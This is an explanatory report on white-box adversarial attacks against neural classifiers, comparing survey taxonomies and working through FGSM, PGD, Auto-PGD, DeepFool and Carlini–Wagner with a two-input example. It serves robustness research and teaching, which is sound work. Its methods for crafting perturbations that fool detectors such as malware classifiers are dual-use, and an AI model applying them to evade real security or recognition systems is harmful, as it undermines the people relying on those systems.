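# White-box adversarial attacks classified by digital or physical form, optimisation or learning, and targeted or untargeted aim

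## What is a white-box adversarial attack?

A white-box adversarial attack uses full knowledge of a neural network to alter an input so that the network produces a wrong output. The alteration is usually small. In an example from MIT lecture notes, faint noise added to a photograph of a pig makes an image-recognition network label it an airliner, although a person still sees a pig. Researchers have built such attacks against face recognition, road-sign recognition, speech transcription and malware detection. Surveys classify the attacks by whether the altered data reach the network directly or through a sensor such as a camera, whether the attacker computes each alteration afresh or trains a second network to produce them, and whether the attacker wants one particular wrong answer or would accept any.

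### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one class label from a fixed set. For a greyscale image, the numbers are the pixel brightnesses, usually rescaled to between 0 and 1. The classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and returns the label of the class with the highest logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials.

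A loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is, given the correct label. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class. It is near zero when that probability is near one, and grows without limit as the probability shrinks towards zero. Training adjusts the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, until the average loss over a large set of labelled examples is low.

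A classifier with two inputs and three classes is small enough to check by hand. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, like the brightnesses of a picture with two pixels, and its logits are

A = 0

B = −3x₁ + 4x₂ − 1.5

C = −5x₁ − 12x₂ + 4.6

Fixing A's logit at zero doesn't restrict the model, because only the differences between logits affect the answer. At the point x = (0.5, 0.5) the logits are 0, −1 and −3.9, so the answer is A, which is also the true class of this input. Softmax gives A a probability of about 72%, B 26.5% and C 1.5%, and the cross-entropy loss is 0.33. If the true class had been C, the loss would have been 4.2. The model answers A wherever the other two logits are both negative, so the border between A and B is the line 4x₂ = 3x₁ + 1.5, and the border between A and C is 5x₁ + 12x₂ = 4.6.

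The input gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each input, with the weights held fixed. Here each slope is a mixture of the slopes of the logits, weighted by the probabilities: 0.265 × (−3, 4) from B plus 0.015 × (−5, −12) from C, or roughly (−0.87, 0.89). Raising x₂ by 0.01 would raise the loss by about 0.009, and raising x₁ by the same amount would lower it by about 0.009. In a deep network the slopes of the logits change from point to point, but backpropagation, the procedure that computes slopes for training, can also compute them for the inputs. Lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania introduce attacks as using the gradient with respect to the input to raise the loss, whereas training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to lower it.

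### Adversarial examples and their discovery

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gives a wrong output while a person would still judge it correctly. The change is called the perturbation and written δ, so a clean input x becomes x + δ. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example similarly, as a natural-looking input that results from a small, well-crafted change to a real one. The condition about human judgement excludes changes that alter the right answer. If someone repaints a picture of a pig until it shows an airliner, for example, a model that labels it "airliner" is correct.

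In 2013, two groups independently found ways to use gradients to compute inputs that fool a model. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first published in 2013) came from computer security and studied whether malicious PDF files could slip past a learned detector. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) examined what image networks learn and coined the term "adversarial examples". According to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018), Szegedy's group had expected that changing a network's answer would take visible changes to the object or its background, but found that almost invisible ones were enough. Researchers had been evading classifiers since 2004, when they began fooling linear spam filters by changing a few words in an email.

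In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations caused far more errors than larger amounts of random noise. They trained a small network with two hidden layers on handwritten digits. Adversarial perturbations with an average size of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors on the same network, and noise of size 0.3, about five times the size of the adversarial perturbation, caused a 5% error rate. The damage therefore depends mostly on the direction of the change, and an attacker can use the gradient to find a harmful direction that random sampling would almost never hit.

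The same experiments included classifiers with no hidden layers, which have the form of the two-input example above. One of these misclassified every training image at an average perturbation of 0.062, only slightly more than the deeper network required. A linear example is therefore a fair model of the basic effect, though it leaves out the curvature that makes adversarial inputs harder to find in real networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that many readers had nonetheless taken the effect for a flaw specific to deep networks.

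### What white-box access means

An attack is white-box if the attacker computes it with full access to the model's architecture, weights and gradients. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, and Biggio and Roli also include knowledge of the training data, whereas the definition in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) requires complete knowledge of the model and its parameters. This difference matters little for the attacks covered here, because an attacker who has the weights can compute the gradient at a given input without the training data. Knowledge of the system's defences matters more, and NIST's definition extends to adaptive attacks, in which the attacker takes those defences into account.

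These are strong assumptions, and many real attackers would not meet them, although anyone can download the weights of an openly released model. Evaluators still make these assumptions to learn the worst case. If a system withstands only attackers who know little about it, its safety depends on keeping its details secret.

Biggio and Roli describe a case that shows the danger of testing with a weaker attack. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and tried to evade it. Their most aggressive strategy worked on only 0.025% of malicious files when the detector used a nonlinear classifier, and they suspected that the nonlinearity was protecting the detector. But their strategy suited linear classifiers. When they later used the gradient-based attack of Biggio and colleagues, nonlinear detectors proved vulnerable too.

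White-box access does not guarantee that an attack finds the worst input. A gradient search can stall in dips and flat regions of a neural network's loss surface, and NIST notes a history of later, stronger attacks breaking published defences. A successful attack proves that an error exists within the attack's limits, but a failed attack may have missed one. Measured robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly under attack, is therefore at best an upper limit on the true figure.

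Attackers without access to the weights can use other methods, which this report does not cover. In a query-based attack, the attacker submits inputs to the model and adjusts the perturbation based on the outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute model, often with white-box methods, and hopes it will also fool the target model.

### How to measure a perturbation

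No formula captures "a person would still judge it correctly", so researchers limit the size of the perturbation instead. They call this limit the budget, written ε, and measure size with a norm. The table shows the size of an arbitrary change to the two-input example, δ = (0.03, −0.04), under each of the four common norms. This change leaves the answer at A.

| Norm | What it measures | Value for δ = (0.03, −0.04) | Region within a budget around x |
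|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of entries changed | 2 | for a budget of 1, the horizontal and vertical lines through x |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.07 | a diamond |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | 0.05 | a disc |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.04 | a square |

An ℓ0 budget limits how many pixels of an image the attacker can change, but not how much each one changes. An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε. Serban and colleagues explain that the ℓ2 norm stays small when many pixels each change a little and grows when one pixel changes a lot.

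The size of a perturbation budget can only be interpreted if the norm is known. A common choice for colour images is an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or eight steps on the usual brightness scale. If every pixel in a 784-pixel greyscale digit changes by that amount, the ℓ2 length of the change is about 0.88. If a single pixel changes from black to white instead, the ℓ2 length is 1. The two changes look nothing alike and differ by a factor of about thirty in ℓ∞, even though their ℓ2 lengths are close.

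The norm is also a poor proxy for human judgement outside images. A malicious file must still work after the attacker changes it. In the PDF task that Biggio and colleagues studied, removing content was not feasible, and adding content could change several features at once. They argued that the measure should reflect the attacker's effort in each application, such as the number of words a spammer can change before the message loses its meaning. Even for images, the choice of measure was still unsettled when Serban and colleagues surveyed the field.

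### The problem an attack solves

An attacker wants two things that pull against each other, a wrong answer and a small change. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey that classifies attacks on the lines described at the start, write the problem as a weighted sum. In simplified notation it reads:

minimise over δ:  D(x, x + δ) + λ · L(x + δ)

D is the distance between the clean and the altered input, typically a norm of δ. L is the attack loss, which falls as the model's output moves towards what the attacker wants. The weight λ sets how much L counts relative to D, so a larger λ makes an error more certain but also makes the perturbation larger. Wu and colleagues include an optional term that encourages a chosen similarity between the model's outputs on x and on x + δ. The model must classify the clean input correctly, since otherwise there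 is no correct prediction to change, and x + δ must be a valid input. For an image, this means that every entry is between 0 and 1.

Most attacks turn one of the sum's two terms into a constraint instead of optimising the sum directly. These attacks fall into two families, depending on which term they constrain. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of more than a hundred attack implementations, calls the families fixed-budget and minimum-norm.

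A fixed-budget attack seeks the greatest error within a given budget:

minimise L(x + δ)  subject to  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A minimum-norm attack seeks the smallest perturbation that causes an error:

minimise ‖δ‖  subject to  the model giving a wrong answer on x + δ

Both forms date from 2013. Biggio and colleagues fixed a maximum distance and minimised the detector's score for "malicious" within it. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest ℓ2 change that would move an image into a chosen class. That problem is hard to solve exactly, so they went back to a weighted sum and searched for a suitable weight. In the two-input classifier, starting from (0.5, 0.5), a fixed-budget attacker would look for the point within, say, 0.1 where A's lead is smallest, and a minimum-norm attacker would look for the nearest point where B or C overtakes A.

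A fixed-budget attack measures robust accuracy at one value of ε. A minimum-norm attack finds a distance for each input, and these distances give the robust accuracy at every budget. Suppose the smallest successful perturbations for five inputs are 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.07 and 0.20. Robust accuracy is then 60% at a budget of 0.03 and 20% at a budget of 0.1. Cinà and colleagues base their comparison on curves of robust accuracy against budget. If an attack misses the smallest perturbation for an input, the curve can overstate the model's robustness.

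Researchers disagree about which form suits a security test. Biggio and Roli regard it as a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimal. An input that only just crosses the decision boundary is easy to defeat by shifting the threshold slightly, and a real attacker who can perturb the input further has no reason to stop there. They add that several defences withstood minimal perturbations but failed against attacks that sought a confident error. They also object that minimal perturbations describe only average robustness, which is true of a report that gives only the mean distance, but much less so of one that uses the distance of every input. Their point about confidence still favours the fixed-budget form for testing defences. The minimum-norm form remains the natural choice for studying how close inputs lie to a model's decision boundaries.

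### Where the three distinctions enter

The formulas so far assume that the model receives x + δ exactly as the attacker computed it. This is true of a digital attack, where the altered data go straight into the model. In a physical attack, the perturbation becomes an object, a pattern of light or a sound, and a sensor turns it back into data. The model then receives T(x + δ), where T represents the changes caused by printing, distance, lighting and the camera. The attacker needs the attack loss to be low after these changes, but does not know exactly what T will be.

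Attacks also differ in how they solve this problem. An optimisation-based attack solves for δ separately for each input. A learning-based attack uses a generator, a second network that takes x as input and outputs δ. The attacker solves for the generator's weights once, by minimising the same kind of sum averaged over many training inputs. Each new perturbation then takes a single run of the generator.

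The attacker's aim determines which label appears in the attack loss. J(x + δ, k) denotes the ordinary cross-entropy loss when k counts as the correct class. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, so it pushes the output away from the true class y, and its attack loss is −J(x + δ, y). A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one answer t, chosen in advance, and its attack loss is J(x + δ, t). In the two-input example, where y is A, an untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier labels the input B or C, but a targeted attack aimed at C fails if the label is B.

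## Where do the three axes come from, and do surveys agree on them?

The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks comes from work on attacker goals in the mid-2010s. In 2018, the organisers of a competition listed digital or physical delivery as a separate dimension, and in 2020 a survey sorted attacks by how the attacker computes them. Surveys now agree closely on how to classify attacks by aim and fairly well on how to separate digital from physical attacks, but they use the term "optimisation-based" in conflicting ways.

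### The first security taxonomies

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) presented the first taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, with spam filters and intrusion detectors as the main applications. The taxonomy has three axes, which eCampusOntario's online textbook chapter *Categories of Attacks* lists as influence, specificity and security violation. The influence axis separates causative attacks, which change the training data, from exploratory attacks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) explains that exploratory attacks leave the training data alone. Specificity is whether the attacker cares about particular inputs or inputs in general. Security violation is the kind of damage, such as wrong decisions or an unusable system.

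All adversarial examples fall into one category of this scheme, because they leave the training data unchanged and cause wrong decisions. The scheme therefore cannot distinguish a printed sticker from an altered file. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) refined the scheme and added an analysis of the costs to attacker and defender. Serban and colleagues consider the taxonomy broad enough to include adversarial examples, although the idea of a minimal perturbation came later. Much of the later literature starts from deep learning instead. Tekeste et al. (2026) observe in *AML* that several recent surveys treat 2014 as the field's first year.

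The specificity axis also explains why "targeted" has two meanings. In the older sense, a targeted attack concerns particular inputs, such as one email that must get past a filter, while in the newer sense it seeks a particular wrong answer. Biggio and Roli call the first "attack specificity" and the second "error specificity". NIST's current taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), uses both senses. It describes targeted poisoning as corrupting the training data so that the model fails on a few chosen samples, and a targeted evasion attack as one that produces a chosen class.

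### From four attacker goals to two

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, distinguishes four goals for an attacker who wants to corrupt a classifier's output. The two-input classifier, which answers A at (0.5, 0.5), can illustrate all four:

- **Confidence reduction** makes the classifier less sure. Moving the input to (0.4, 0.6) lowers the probability of A from 72% to 57%, but the answer is still A.
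- **Misclassification** changes the answer to anything other than A.
- **Targeted misclassification** produces any input that receives a chosen label. If the attacker wants C, the all-black picture (0, 0) is enough, because C's logit there is 4.6 and the others are zero or negative.
- **Source/target misclassification** gives a specific input a chosen label, so the attacker must start from (0.5, 0.5) and reach C.

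Misclassification is now usually called an untargeted attack. Most papers use "targeted attack" to mean source/target misclassification, and Papernot's paper puts the 2013 attack of Szegedy and colleagues in this category. An input with a chosen label but no source class is a "fooling image". It may not look like anything to a person, so it falls outside the usual definition of an adversarial example.

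*Adversarial Examples* (2018) still lists confidence reduction as an aim, but notes that the literature on adversarial examples does not explore it. Two years later, Serban and colleagues listed only untargeted and targeted attacks. The omission could matter for systems that send uncertain cases to a person. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing detector that works this way, and an attacker who lowered its confidence on many pages could overload the analysts without changing any labels.

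### Digital and physical attacks in the 2017 competition

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) classifies attacks by the outcome the attacker wants, by the attacker's knowledge of the model, and by how the attacker feeds data into the model. The third criterion separates digital from physical attacks. The paper describes a competition that Google Brain organised at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference, where the organisers ran teams' attacks against other teams' defences.

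The boundary between digital and physical attacks is not perfectly sharp. Kurakin and colleagues describe a digital attacker who uploads a PNG image to a web service. Such files usually store each brightness as one of 256 levels, so the model receives a rounded version of what the attacker computed. Rounding moves each entry by at most about 0.002, but they note that it can sometimes defeat the minimal perturbations of Szegedy's method. This case still differs from a physical attack because the attacker knows the rounding rule in advance and can allow for it.

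The competition's scheme does not classify attacks by how the attacker computes the perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues describe adversarial transformation networks, an early kind of trained generator, but list them with gradient methods under white-box digital attacks.

### Sorting attacks by strategy

Serban and colleagues introduced this missing dimension in 2020 and called it "strategy". It covers the type of perturbation, which may be added noise or a geometric transformation such as a rotation, and the type of algorithm. They distinguish three types of algorithm:

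- **Optimisation** attacks search for a solution to the minimum-norm problem or a variant of it.
- **Sensitivity analysis** attacks measure how much each input contributes to the output, and perturb the sensitive ones.
- **Generative** attacks learn a distribution of adversarial perturbations and draw new ones from it.

This division puts two of the best-known white-box attacks in different categories. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and moves back into the allowed region whenever a step leaves it, counts as sensitivity analysis. The Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W), which minimises a weighted sum of perturbation size and attack loss, counts as optimisation.

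Serban and colleagues describe sensitivity attacks as generally faster, and also simpler because optimisation attacks rely on tools that are uncommon in neural-network training, such as the L-BFGS algorithm. Szegedy's attack does use L-BFGS, but C&W, according to Kurakin and colleagues, uses Adam, a standard training algorithm.

The division makes more sense for black-box attacks. Without the weights, an attacker can hardly do a sensitivity analysis but can still run an optimiser that only needs queries. Three of the four attacks that Serban and colleagues list as purely black-box are optimisation attacks. This difference disappears in the white-box setting because PGD and C&W both follow gradients.

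### The seven distinctions of Wu and colleagues

The scheme that includes all three axes comes from Wu and colleagues. They first divide adversarial examples by access into white-box, black-box and transfer-based. They then draw seven distinctions within the white-box branch, five by type of perturbation and two by type of output.

| Distinction | Group | What separates the two sides |
|---|---|---|
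| Optimisation-based or learning-based | perturbation | solving for each input, or training a generator |
| Digital or physical | perturbation | data go straight into the model, or pass through the world and a sensor |
| Sample-specific or sample-agnostic | perturbation | each input has its own perturbation, or all share one |
| Additive or non-additive | perturbation | adding δ, or transforming the input, for example by rotation |
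| Dense or sparse | perturbation | changing every entry, or only some |
| Untargeted or targeted | output | any wrong answer, or a chosen one |
| Factorised or structured | output | a single label, or a sequence such as a caption |

Below the level of access, Wu and colleagues' taxonomy works more like a set of labels than a hierarchy, though they call it hierarchical, because every attack has a value in each row. A typical PGD attack on an image classifier, for instance, is optimisation-based, digital, sample-specific, additive and dense, has a factorised output, and can be targeted or untargeted. These seven two-way choices allow 128 combinations, compared with eight for the three axes alone. Many of the combinations have few examples, since the survey describes most existing work as digital, sample-specific, additive, dense and aimed at factorised outputs.

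This grouping is from the January 2024 version of a preprint by Wu and colleagues that first appeared in 2023. The *International Journal of Computer Vision* published the survey in May 2026, but the companion website, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, dates it to 2025, so it may appear under any of these years.

### Two meanings of "optimisation-based"

Wu and colleagues contrast optimisation-based attacks with trained generators, so PGD and C&W both count as optimisation-based. Within that group, they place PGD with the ℓ∞ methods that follow the sign of the gradient and C&W with the ℓ2 methods. But the norm does not reliably separate the two attacks, since Vassilev and colleagues point out that PGD also works with the ℓ2 norm and that C&W has versions for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

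*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, August 2025), a survey, makes nearly the same main division. Its single "gradient-based (optimization-based)" class covers attacks that optimise one image or perturbation at a time. The alternative is a generative model that learns a whole distribution of deceptive images. The survey also writes the general attack problem in fixed-budget form. In that form, following the gradient is a way of solving the optimisation problem, so there is little reason to separate gradient-based attacks from optimisation-based ones.

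*Quantum-Enhanced Adversarial Robustness in Artificial Intelligence* (Sen, 2026), a review from May 2026, separates gradient-based attacks, such as PGD, from optimisation-based attacks, such as C&W. In this scheme, a gradient-based attack uses the slope of the loss to find a direction that increases the error, and an optimisation-based attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. The review has no class for trained generators.

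The labels "gradient-based" and "optimisation-based" overlap, because PGD and C&W both use gradients to solve an optimisation problem. Kurakin and colleagues find the name PGD confusing, since "projected gradient descent" already refers to a general optimisation method. Sen says optimisation-based attacks take more computation because they are iterative, but also describes PGD as iterative, so iteration does not separate the two classes.

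Sen's definition of an optimisation-based attack is close to that of a minimum-norm attack, while PGD is a fixed-budget attack. "Minimum-norm" and "fixed-budget" would be clearer names for the two groups this review separates. Wu instead classifies attacks by whether the attacker has to repeat the search for every input.

### How NIST divides evasion attacks

The stated goal of the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is to create a standard terminology that unifies existing work. They first separate predictive AI, which includes classifiers, from generative AI. They then sort attacks on predictive AI by the stage of learning and by the attacker's objectives, capabilities and knowledge. They call attacks that alter the inputs of a trained model "evasion" and class them as violations of integrity.

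Vassilev and colleagues divide black-box evasion by what the model returns to the attacker. Score-based attacks use confidence scores or logits, and decision-based attacks use only the final label. They group white-box evasion under four headings: optimisation-based methods, universal attacks, physically realisable attacks and other data modalities. The first heading includes PGD, C&W and the attacks of Szegedy and Biggio, which they say can be targeted or untargeted. Like Sen's review, their taxonomy has no heading for trained generators.

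The four headings are a convenient way to arrange examples, but an attack can belong under several of them at once. A universal attack, which finds one perturbation for many images, also involves repeated optimisation. An attack on speech recognition appears under modalities, although the attacker optimises the sound wave.

| Source | PGD | C&W | Trained generators | Physical attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
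| Kurakin and colleagues | no class by method | no class by method | no class by method | one side of a separate dimension |
| Serban and colleagues | sensitivity analysis | optimisation | generative | no category |
| Wu and colleagues | optimisation-based | optimisation-based | learning-based | one side of a separate distinction |
| Vassilev and colleagues | optimisation-based | optimisation-based | no class | a heading beside optimisation |
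| Guo and colleagues | gradient-based (optimisation-based) | gradient-based (optimisation-based) | generative model-based | one of three domains |
| Sen | gradient-based | optimisation-based | no class | one side of "environment" |

The surveys also disagree in a smaller way that the last column doesn't show. Guo and colleagues divide attacks into pixel-space, physically realisable and latent-space ones, where a latent-space attack manipulates a network's internal representation of an image. This division mixes two questions, because "physically realisable" describes how the perturbation reaches the model, while "pixel-space" and "latent-space" describe where the attacker makes the change.

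Almost every survey places expectation over transformation, a technique that optimises a perturbation over many simulated views, under a different heading. Wu and colleagues discuss it under physical perturbations, Serban and colleagues under geometric transformations, and Vassilev and colleagues in their section on transfer between models.

### Comparing tables from different surveys

The number of attacks classed as optimisation can change considerably with the definition. Serban and colleagues list 24 white-box attacks. They label nine as optimisation, five of which use geometric transformations, 11 as sensitivity analysis and four as generative. Under Wu's criterion, the 11 sensitivity attacks would also count as optimisation because none of them relies on a generator, which would raise the total from nine to 20. Two of the 20 would still not quite fit the idea of solving a new problem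 for each input, because they compute a single perturbation for many images.

The success rates of two attacks are comparable only at the same perturbation budget and in the same norm. Sen writes that optimisation-based attacks are often stealthier and more effective. But a higher success rate for C&W does not show that it is stronger than PGD if C&W may use as large a perturbation as it needs while PGD must stay within a fixed budget.

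The examples in a taxonomy table can also mislead readers into thinking an attack has only one aim. Sen's table gives C&W as the example of a targeted attack, but Serban and colleagues list it as both targeted and untargeted. Their catalogue lists PGD only as untargeted, but Kurakin and colleagues give a targeted version of the iterative method behind it.

The most serious risk is misjudging a defence. PGD and C&W both depend on the model's gradients, but a developer who reports that a model withstood one "gradient-based" and one "optimisation-based" attack can seem to have run two independent tests. Kurakin and colleagues describe gradient masking, in which a defence makes those gradients useless without moving the decision boundaries much. Such a defence could stop both attacks while leaving nearly all the adversarial examples in place.

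## How does an optimisation-based attack find its perturbation?

An optimisation-based attack computes the gradient at the current input and uses it to change the input. Most versions repeat this many times. A fixed-budget attack searches a region of known size for the input with the highest loss. A minimum-norm attack solves a harder problem, which is to find the smallest region that still contains an adversarial example.

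The two-input classifier is simple enough to solve exactly. At (0.5, 0.5) it predicts A, and B's logit is 1 lower than A's. B's logit falls by 3 for each unit of x₁ and rises by 4 for each unit of x₂. Lowering x₁ and raising x₂ by the same amount closes the gap at a rate of 7 per unit, so the smallest sufficient perturbation in ℓ∞ is just over 1/7, or about 0.143. In ℓ2, the shortest route follows the slope (−3, 4), which has length 5, so the perturbation must be just over 1/5, or 0.2. Class C is further away in both norms, at about 0.23 in ℓ∞ and 0.3 in ℓ2.

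### One signed step: FGSM

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced, takes a single step. It treats the loss as a straight-line function with the slopes that the gradient gives. Because an ℓ∞ budget limits each entry separately, the straight-line loss is highest when every entry moves by the full ε in its own uphill direction:

δ = ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

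Here ∇J(x, y) is the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the true class y with respect to the input x, and the sign function replaces each component of that gradient with +1 or −1. The attack requires only one pass of backpropagation.

In the example, the gradient is (−0.87, 0.89). With ε = 0.2, the attack steps by (−0.2, +0.2) to (0.3, 0.7), where B's logit is 0.4 and the answer changes from A to B. The loss rises by 0.59, more than the 0.35 predicted by the straight-line approximation, because the slope steepens as B gains probability. With ε = 0.1, B's logit only reaches −0.3, so the attack fails, as would any perturbation smaller than 1/7.

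Small steps do much damage because their effects add up over many inputs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* considers a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output changes by ε × m × n. For a digit with 784 pixels and ε = 0.25, that is 196 times m. If each input moved in a random direction instead and the weights were all the same size, the changes would mostly cancel and typically total about 7 times m. This helps to explain why random noise did little harm in the experiments of Szegedy and colleagues.

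The same paper tested FGSM on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25. A linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits, and a neural network 89.4%. This budget is large, but people can still read the digits because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. For a two-class linear model, FGSM finds the worst perturbation in the ℓ∞ budget exactly. It raised the error rate of one such model, trained to tell 3s from 7s, from 1.6% to 99%. In a deep network, the gradient changes over the course of a step, so a single long step can miss the worst perturbation.

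### Many small steps: the basic iterative method and PGD

The basic iterative method recomputes the gradient after each of many small steps. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, introduced it with this update:

xₖ₊₁ = P( xₖ + α · sign(∇J(xₖ, y)) )

The search starts at the clean input and moves in steps of size α. If a step takes an entry more than ε from its clean value, the function P moves it back to the nearest permitted value. P also keeps each entry within the valid brightness range. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by one brightness level out of 255 per step, and took slightly more steps than a pixel needs to reach the limit ε. For example, they took ten steps when ε was 8 levels.

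They compared the methods on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes. FGSM halved the accuracy of an Inception v3 network at the smallest budget of 2 levels, but raising the budget to 32 levels hardly lowered it further. Accuracy approached zero only at 128 levels, where the noise hides the content from people as well. The basic iterative method lowered accuracy more than FGSM at budgets below 48 levels and left the images recognisable.

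Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update but starts from a random point inside the budget. In the example classifier, the starting point can determine whether the attack succeeds. With ε = 0.2, the search region is a square with corners at (0.3, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.7). A search that starts at (0.5, 0.5) reaches the corner (0.3, 0.7), where the answer is B. A search that starts lower in the square, such as at (0.5, 0.35), moves towards C instead and ends at (0.3, 0.3). Every permitted step from there lowers the loss, but the answer is still A because C lies just outside the square. About 22% of random starts end in that corner, so five independent starts would all fail only about once in 2,000 attempts.

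Image networks seem to have far fewer such traps. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The searches ended at many different points, about as far apart as random points in the region, but the final losses for any one image were nearly the same. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much higher losses, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand the others too. They acknowledged that there could be isolated higher peaks that gradient methods rarely reach.

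For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead of taking the sign of each component, and P shortens any perturbation longer than ε. Otherwise the procedure is the same.

### Letting progress set the step size: Auto-PGD

PGD's results depend on the step size, which the user has to choose. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that with a fixed step size the loss levels off after a few iterations, so running PGD for longer adds little. With their variant, Auto-PGD (APGD), the user sets only the number of iterations.

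APGD starts with a step of 2ε, the full width of the search region, and mixes a quarter of the previous move into each new one. At set checkpoints it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint, when the step size was left unchanged. After halving, the search resumes from the best point it has found. In a run of 100 iterations the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack explores widely at first and then refines its answer more and more often.

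On networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist PGD, and on similar ones from another group, APGD reached a higher loss than PGD with momentum at any of seven fixed step sizes. It also beat the best of six PGD versions on 32 of 43 defended models when both used cross-entropy. The average gain was small, though: robust accuracy was 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the best single PGD setting. Mądry's conjecture therefore holds up fairly well as a claim about maximising a given loss, but it leaves open whether cross-entropy is the right loss to maximise.

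### Searching for the smallest perturbation: L-BFGS and DeepFool

Minimum-norm attacks face an awkward constraint. The label stays the same as the input moves, then changes abruptly at the boundary, so the condition "the model gives a wrong answer" has no useful gradient. The weighted sum that Szegedy and colleagues used replaces it with a cross-entropy term for the target class t:

minimise over δ:  ‖δ‖₂² + λ · J(x + δ, t)

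They solved this with a version of L-BFGS that keeps every pixel within its valid range. L-BFGS uses recent gradients to estimate how the function curves. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) compares this conversion to the method of Lagrange multipliers, which replaces a constraint with a penalty for breaking it.

DeepFool needs no weight. It treats the classifier as linear near the current point, computes the shortest step to the nearest boundary, takes that step and repeats the calculation from the new point. For a boundary where w·x + b = 0, the shortest step is

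δ = −(w·x + b) · w / ‖w‖₂²

In the example, A's lead over B is 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 1.5, which equals 1 at the starting point. Here w is (3, −4) and its squared length is 25, so the step is (−0.12, +0.16), with length 0.2. The boundary with C is 0.3 away, so DeepFool moves towards the closer boundary with B and reaches it in one step, leaving A and B tied. According to *Adversarial Examples*, DeepFool multiplies the final perturbation by a small constant to push the input across the boundary. A factor of 1.02 would raise B's logit to 0.02.

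A deep network's decision boundaries are curved, so each step is only the best one for the current approximation. *DeepFool* (2015) describes the method as greedy, with no guarantee of finding the smallest perturbation. The perturbations were very small in practice, but the next attack found smaller ones.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, kept the weighted sum of Szegedy's attack but replaced the loss, the treatment of pixel limits and the search for the weight. The new loss uses logits:

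f(x + δ) = max( highest logit of any other class − logit of t, −κ )

With κ = 0, f is positive while another class scores higher than the target and zero once the target's score matches the highest of the others. After that, the attack only shrinks the perturbation. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the target leads by κ, which makes the misclassification more confident.

Carlini and Wagner tried seven loss functions. The worst was cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, which produced perturbations about three times as large as the best. They traced the problem to the weight λ. Near a clean image, small changes barely affect the probability of the target class, so λ has to be enormous before the search moves. The probability becomes exponentially more sensitive as the image approaches the boundary, and with the same λ, the size of the perturbation then has almost no effect on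 the search. For one of the probability-based losses, the average slope was 2⁻²⁰ at the clean image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. Logits change almost linearly between the two images, so one λ can work for the whole search.

To keep pixels valid, the attack optimises a new variable w and sets

x + δ = ½ (tanh(w) + 1)

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, each pixel lies between 0 and 1 for any w. The attacker can then use an ordinary optimiser without clipping values after each step. Clipping can disrupt optimisers that use momentum. Carlini and Wagner used Adam because it converged faster than the alternatives, although the final quality was the same.

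A binary search then looks for the smallest λ that succeeds. In the example, with B as the target, λ = 0.04 gives δ = (−0.06, 0.08), and B's logit only reaches −0.5. At λ = 0.08, the solution is (−0.12, 0.16), exactly on the boundary. An exact solver would return the same point for any larger λ. On real networks trained on MNIST, however, the attack rarely succeeded with λ below 0.1, and with λ above 1 it always succeeded but with larger perturbations.

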